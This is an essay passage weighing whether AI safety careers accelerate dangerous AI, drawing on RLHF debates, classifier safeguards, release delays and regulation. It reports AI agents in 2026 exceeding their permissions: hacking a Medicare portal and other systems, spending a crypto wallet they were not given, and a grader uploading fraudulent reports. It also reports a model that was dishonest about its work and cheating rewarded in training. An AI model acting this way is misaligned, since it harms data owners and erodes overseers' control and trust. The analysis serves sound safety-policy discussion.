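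This argument is a good defence of a researcher who chooses to work on leveraging, since no one can say which accident that researcher would otherwise have prevented. People expect governments to protect them, so it is less convincing as a defence of a government that prefers liability to licensing because liability lets more accidents through. The argument also implies that the engineers in the Crucial Scenario must save the city, because they know they can.

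Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation across a whole field. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, although Cappelen and colleagues trace New Jersey's continuing ban on self-service petrol to similar fears. They also doubt that unrest would spread across borders. Discontented workers in the United States would have little influence on Chinese AI policy, and countries without a ban could expect faster economic growth. Rapid automation would also make people more dependent on AI, which would make a ban harder to achieve.

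### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into computers without permission. In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI expected such attacks to become more common (Rowe, *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*, 2026). It then set up a public page about its misbehaving agents. By mid-October, the page listed 19 incidents, most from May or June (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

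In one case, a model got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The question of whether this was ethical had come up repeatedly in its written reasoning. Another model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned".

The incident with the largest political effect was in Australia. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. The prime minister's office heard of it nine days later. OpenAI found no evidence that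 the agent had accessed patients' records.

These incidents were far below the 10,000-death threshold that *A Climb to Armageddon?* sets for a failure, and no deaths were reported. They are therefore evidence only of how governments respond to small warnings.

In November, the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. It could penalise companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted 18 recommendations from an official review. The review suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".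 The breach seems to have strengthened existing plans, since Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, in *AI in Australia's interests*, had already promised national standards for AI.

A US House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). At a Senate hearing in September, Republican senator Josh Hawley argued for making developers pay for the damage their systems cause. But senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would hand China the lead, as Liu reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). Cappelen and colleagues describe this race problem.

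None of this halted AI development. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, delayed training its next model, but not because of an incident. Governments mostly responded with proposals to prevent or punish further accidents. The Australian plan combines independent checks with penalties, so it doesn't fit neatly under either licensing or liability.

The incidents had a clear AI cause, but they were small, and OpenAI treated them as problems it could fix. It strengthened its security, extended its monitoring and blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. This is close to what Sterri and Skjelbred predicted. Forlini quotes a less reassuring explanation from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who said automated graders may have rewarded successful cheating during training and so made it more likely to happen again. In October, one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload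 fraudulent reports.

Some safety work also creates warnings. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and without that review the Australian government might never have heard of it. But the warnings came late. When OpenAI disclosed the cryptocurrency case, it had already replaced that family of models with a newer flagship, GPT-6 Astra. By contrast, blocking internet access during training may prevent the next such breach and so remove a reason for governments to act. But after the breaches of 2026, governments moved towards regulation, and there is little sign that one more breach of the same size would have brought a ban.

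## Which safety careers would the argument count against?

A person choosing a career decides whether to add their own work to what others would do anyway, not whether a whole safety measure goes ahead. The fair comparison is therefore between the world with them in the job and the world with somebody else in it, or nobody. The anti-safety argument counts against a job if having that person in it leaves AI more powerful when it first fails (the Comparison premise) and does too little to prevent the failure or limit its damage.

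The argument would count against some safety jobs much more than others. An engineer who makes a model safe enough to sell may help the company earn the money to build a stronger one, while a tester who finds a fault may hold back a release.

### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the subject of the best-known dispute over whether a safety technique sped up AI. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to give answers the second scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, as a first step towards aligning more powerful systems. But a chatbot that does what people ask is also a better product, and OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

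Christiano (2023) defended work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have put basic solutions into practice. He also thought RLHF mattered little to profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. A critic in the comments replied that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and that RLHF was mostly responsible. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success to its chat format, its easy access and the public's surprise at how good language models had become.

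The two were closer on the numbers than this suggests. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be a 2% to 5% increase. Christiano was willing to accept that figure, and estimated that it might bring artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human abilities) forward by one or two weeks. He thought his own work had perhaps brought it forward by a few days. The critic expected a larger effect because more of the new money would go directly into building AGI.

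Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, is some evidence against Christiano. His critic argued that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF and that the product was not commercially viable. If so, RLHF was more important to the industry than Christiano allowed, but the argument relies on another commentator's guess about how Microsoft trained Sydney.

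Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did no harm but also no good. Christiano answered that doing things sooner, and in a different way, matters. The same is true of most safety jobs. Being replaceable reduces both the harm and the good a person does, though not always equally. Companies had commercial reasons to make RLHF work, but weaker reasons to study how it might fail with more powerful systems. A safety researcher who studied those failures therefore probably added more than one who made RLHF work a little better.

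### Testing for side effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed a test for research of this kind. Researchers first measure how much a method improves a safety score, such as resistance to deliberate attacks. They then check whether it also improves scores for general ability, such as image recognition accuracy or rewards in Atari games. Work passes if it improves the balance between safety and ability. More cautious researchers can look for methods that leave general ability roughly unchanged.

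RLHF can do badly on this test because users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences about tasks tends to make a model smarter. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest teaching models about lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, instead. Making a model more accurate also clearly makes it more capable, so they recommend that researchers who want truthful AI work on honesty, or on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right.

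The test works better for research methods than for jobs, because it doesn't measure what a company does with a safer model. Hendrycks and Mazeika responded to the objection that safety work could create a false sense of security and lead companies to deploy models earlier. They replied that many companies clearly had no credible safety effort, though the field should guard against this problem in future. That was a reasonable answer in 2022, but by 2026 companies were using safety work to help decide which models to sell.

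In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of organisations that defend computer systems or run critical software, because it worried that criminals could use such a model for serious cyberattacks. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had thought that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

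New safeguards made the release possible, and Anthropic's launch announcement described them as "now robust enough for a general release". Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request, and a weaker model answers if the request seems to concern cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities. The weaker model answers in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would defeat the safeguards generally, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial.

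A classifier doesn't make a model more capable, so it would easily pass Hendrycks and Mazeika's test. But the people who built these classifiers helped a more powerful model reach the public sooner, and sales of that model can help pay for the next one. Their work fits the Comparison premise better than most alignment research does.

But Anthropic had already built the model, and the classifiers mainly affected who could use it. They also extended earlier safeguards and may protect later models. Whether an extra classifier engineer did harm therefore depends on what the company would have done without that engineer. The engineer brought the release forward if Anthropic would otherwise have kept the model restricted, but made the release safer if competition would have forced it anyway.

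### Problems that company leaders can't see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, turned this worry into a general argument about what safety researchers should work on. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. They are unlikely to let an AI be deployed while a legible problem appears unsolved. Solving that problem removes a reason to wait, which leaves less time to work on problems they don't see or understand. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or negative expected value, much like work that makes AI more capable.

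Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne object to postponing a failure, whereas Dai objects to bringing deployment forward. Dai's argument also doesn't depend on the Certain Failure premise, since researchers might solve the hidden problems if they had more time.

Suppose a good outcome requires solving two problems, one visible to leaders and one hidden. Researchers will solve the visible problem in six years, or in five with your help. Each year they have a 10% chance of solving the hidden one. If leaders deploy the AI as soon as researchers solve the visible problem, your help cuts the chance of a good outcome from 47% to 41%, because it removes a year of work on the hidden problem.

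Now suppose that leaders will deploy after five years whatever happens. Without your help, the visible problem is still there and a good outcome is impossible, while with it the chance of a good outcome is 41%. On these figures, taking the job does harm only if you are more than 87% sure that leaders would wait. However, the example favors visible work because your help arrives just in time. If impatient leaders would deploy after three years, it would come too late to do any good.

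Several people who replied to Dai doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is evidence that leaders would wait, but it lasted only a few months and concerned misuse, which is easy for a company to understand.

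A second reply is that easier problems teach people how to solve harder ones. Dai attributes this view to Christiano, who saw aligning current models as preparation for aligning more powerful ones. Dai would ask him whether working on some even less visible problem would be safer and more valuable. That question doesn't really answer the reply, because the less visible problem might also depend on easier ones.

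Another commenter was suspicious of any argument that people should avoid making something better because others will react badly. The commenter wrote that the standard answer to such arguments is "good things are good". Dai replied that people who make AI more capable could say the same, since everyone eventually wants AI that is both capable and safe. The commenter thought capabilities research was different because it directly builds the dangerous thing. The commenter seems right on this point. The direct benefit of fixing a fault is usually more certain than how a company will react, so a prediction about the reaction needs good evidence. The release of Fable 5 is such evidence for classifiers, but few other kinds of safety work are so clearly linked to a release.

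Dai recommends making hidden problems visible, which he considers almost as good as solving them. Researchers should also be ready to move on once leaders understand a problem, even if their organisation would find it easier to continue. People could still follow this advice at an AI company. Dai had felt uneasy when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to work on alignment, but when a commenter suggested that someone could go there to explain hidden problems to the staff, Dai called it a good point.

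If leaders deploy AI despite the problems they can see, following Dai's advice and showing them more may not stop them. Some problems may also be obscure because they aren't very important, as one commenter warned, and working on those would draw scarce researchers away from urgent work. But explaining a hidden problem rarely speeds up a release, so it is a safer choice for anyone who takes the anti-safety argument seriously. Unlike accident leveraging, it can also warn people without an accident.

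### Testers and delays

People who test models for dangerous behaviour can have the opposite effect from people who build safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but did worse than its predecessor on two safety measures. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission.

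OpenAI decided to work on the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable. A defender of the anti-safety argument could say that the testers prevented a weaker model from failing, so the first failure would come from a stronger one. But without the tests, OpenAI would probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra and built the stronger model as well. The testers removed one source of danger and told the company what to fix next. Their work could still reduce the total harm even if it made the first failure worse.

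Testing also produced a public warning, though Zeff described the decision as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. If a tester's findings never leave the company, outsiders get no such warning, and if managers ignore bad results, the tester's work may only make a release look safer than it is.

Safety staff can also press a company to slow down. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American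 companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay probably sets dangerous capabilities back by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported a median estimate of 2 to 3 days from the AI Futures Project's model, which he thought was slightly too low. Anthropic is delaying one training run while its other research continues. A commenter on the announcement wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for something else anyway.

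A shorter wait can achieve more if the company repeats it. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that repeating this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days.

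These forecasts come from one model and depend on its assumptions about how AI speeds up research. They still suggest that an employee with some influence should push for a rule that applies to every new AI model before asking for a single postponement. Even then, the time gained helps only if somebody uses it well. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, probably with an international agreement.

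Working for a leading company also has a drawback. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, especially if it is ahead, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, but if he is right, sought-after candidates can influence several companies just by explaining why they chose one job over the others.

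Employees can also act together. In July 2026, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. Signing it probably didn't make AI more powerful, although many of the signatories' ordinary jobs do.

### Writing the rules

The argument seems to count less against policy work, because a rule that holds back the most powerful systems also limits how powerful AI is when it first fails. But a badly targeted rule can make AI less safe for a different reason. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled a general developer, who builds an AI system, and a specialist, who adapts it for a particular use such as medicine. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue.

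In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table shows the paper's example, assuming the companies split the revenue equally.

| Rule | Safety added by general developer | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
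| General developer must reach 0.5 and specialist must reach 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no rule, each company adds 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.50. If the law requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, the general developer can stop paying for safety, because the specialist will make up the difference and still earn a tiny profit. Final safety then falls to 0.49. Stronger rules for both companies double final safety and raise both profits, because each company can count on the other to do its share.

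Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version, some weak rule for the specialist alone will lower safety however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets some of it. The model assumes that customers pay more for safer products, and it leaves out disasters and growing AI power, so it can't confirm the Comparison premise. The fall in safety in the example is also very small. Still, the result gives a policy adviser good reason not to count every new safety law as progress, because a law that binds only the hospitals and small firms using AI could let the companies that build it do less to make it safe.

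### Questions to ask about a job

Job titles are a poor guide to any of this, since two people on the same safety team may have opposite effects on a release. A candidate could learn more by asking the employer, and people who have left, some specific questions:

- If nobody filled this post, would the company delay its next model, release it with weaker protection, or hire someone else within a month?
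- When did this team last find a serious problem, and did the company change its plans?
- Would the work still protect people from a much more powerful model, or would it only fix faults in the current one?
- Does the work also improve the model's scores on general tests, and does anyone check?
- Which dangers do the company's leaders not take seriously, and would the job leave time to study them?
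- May staff publish bad results or report them to a regulator?
- For a policy job, would the proposed rules bind the companies that build the most powerful models?
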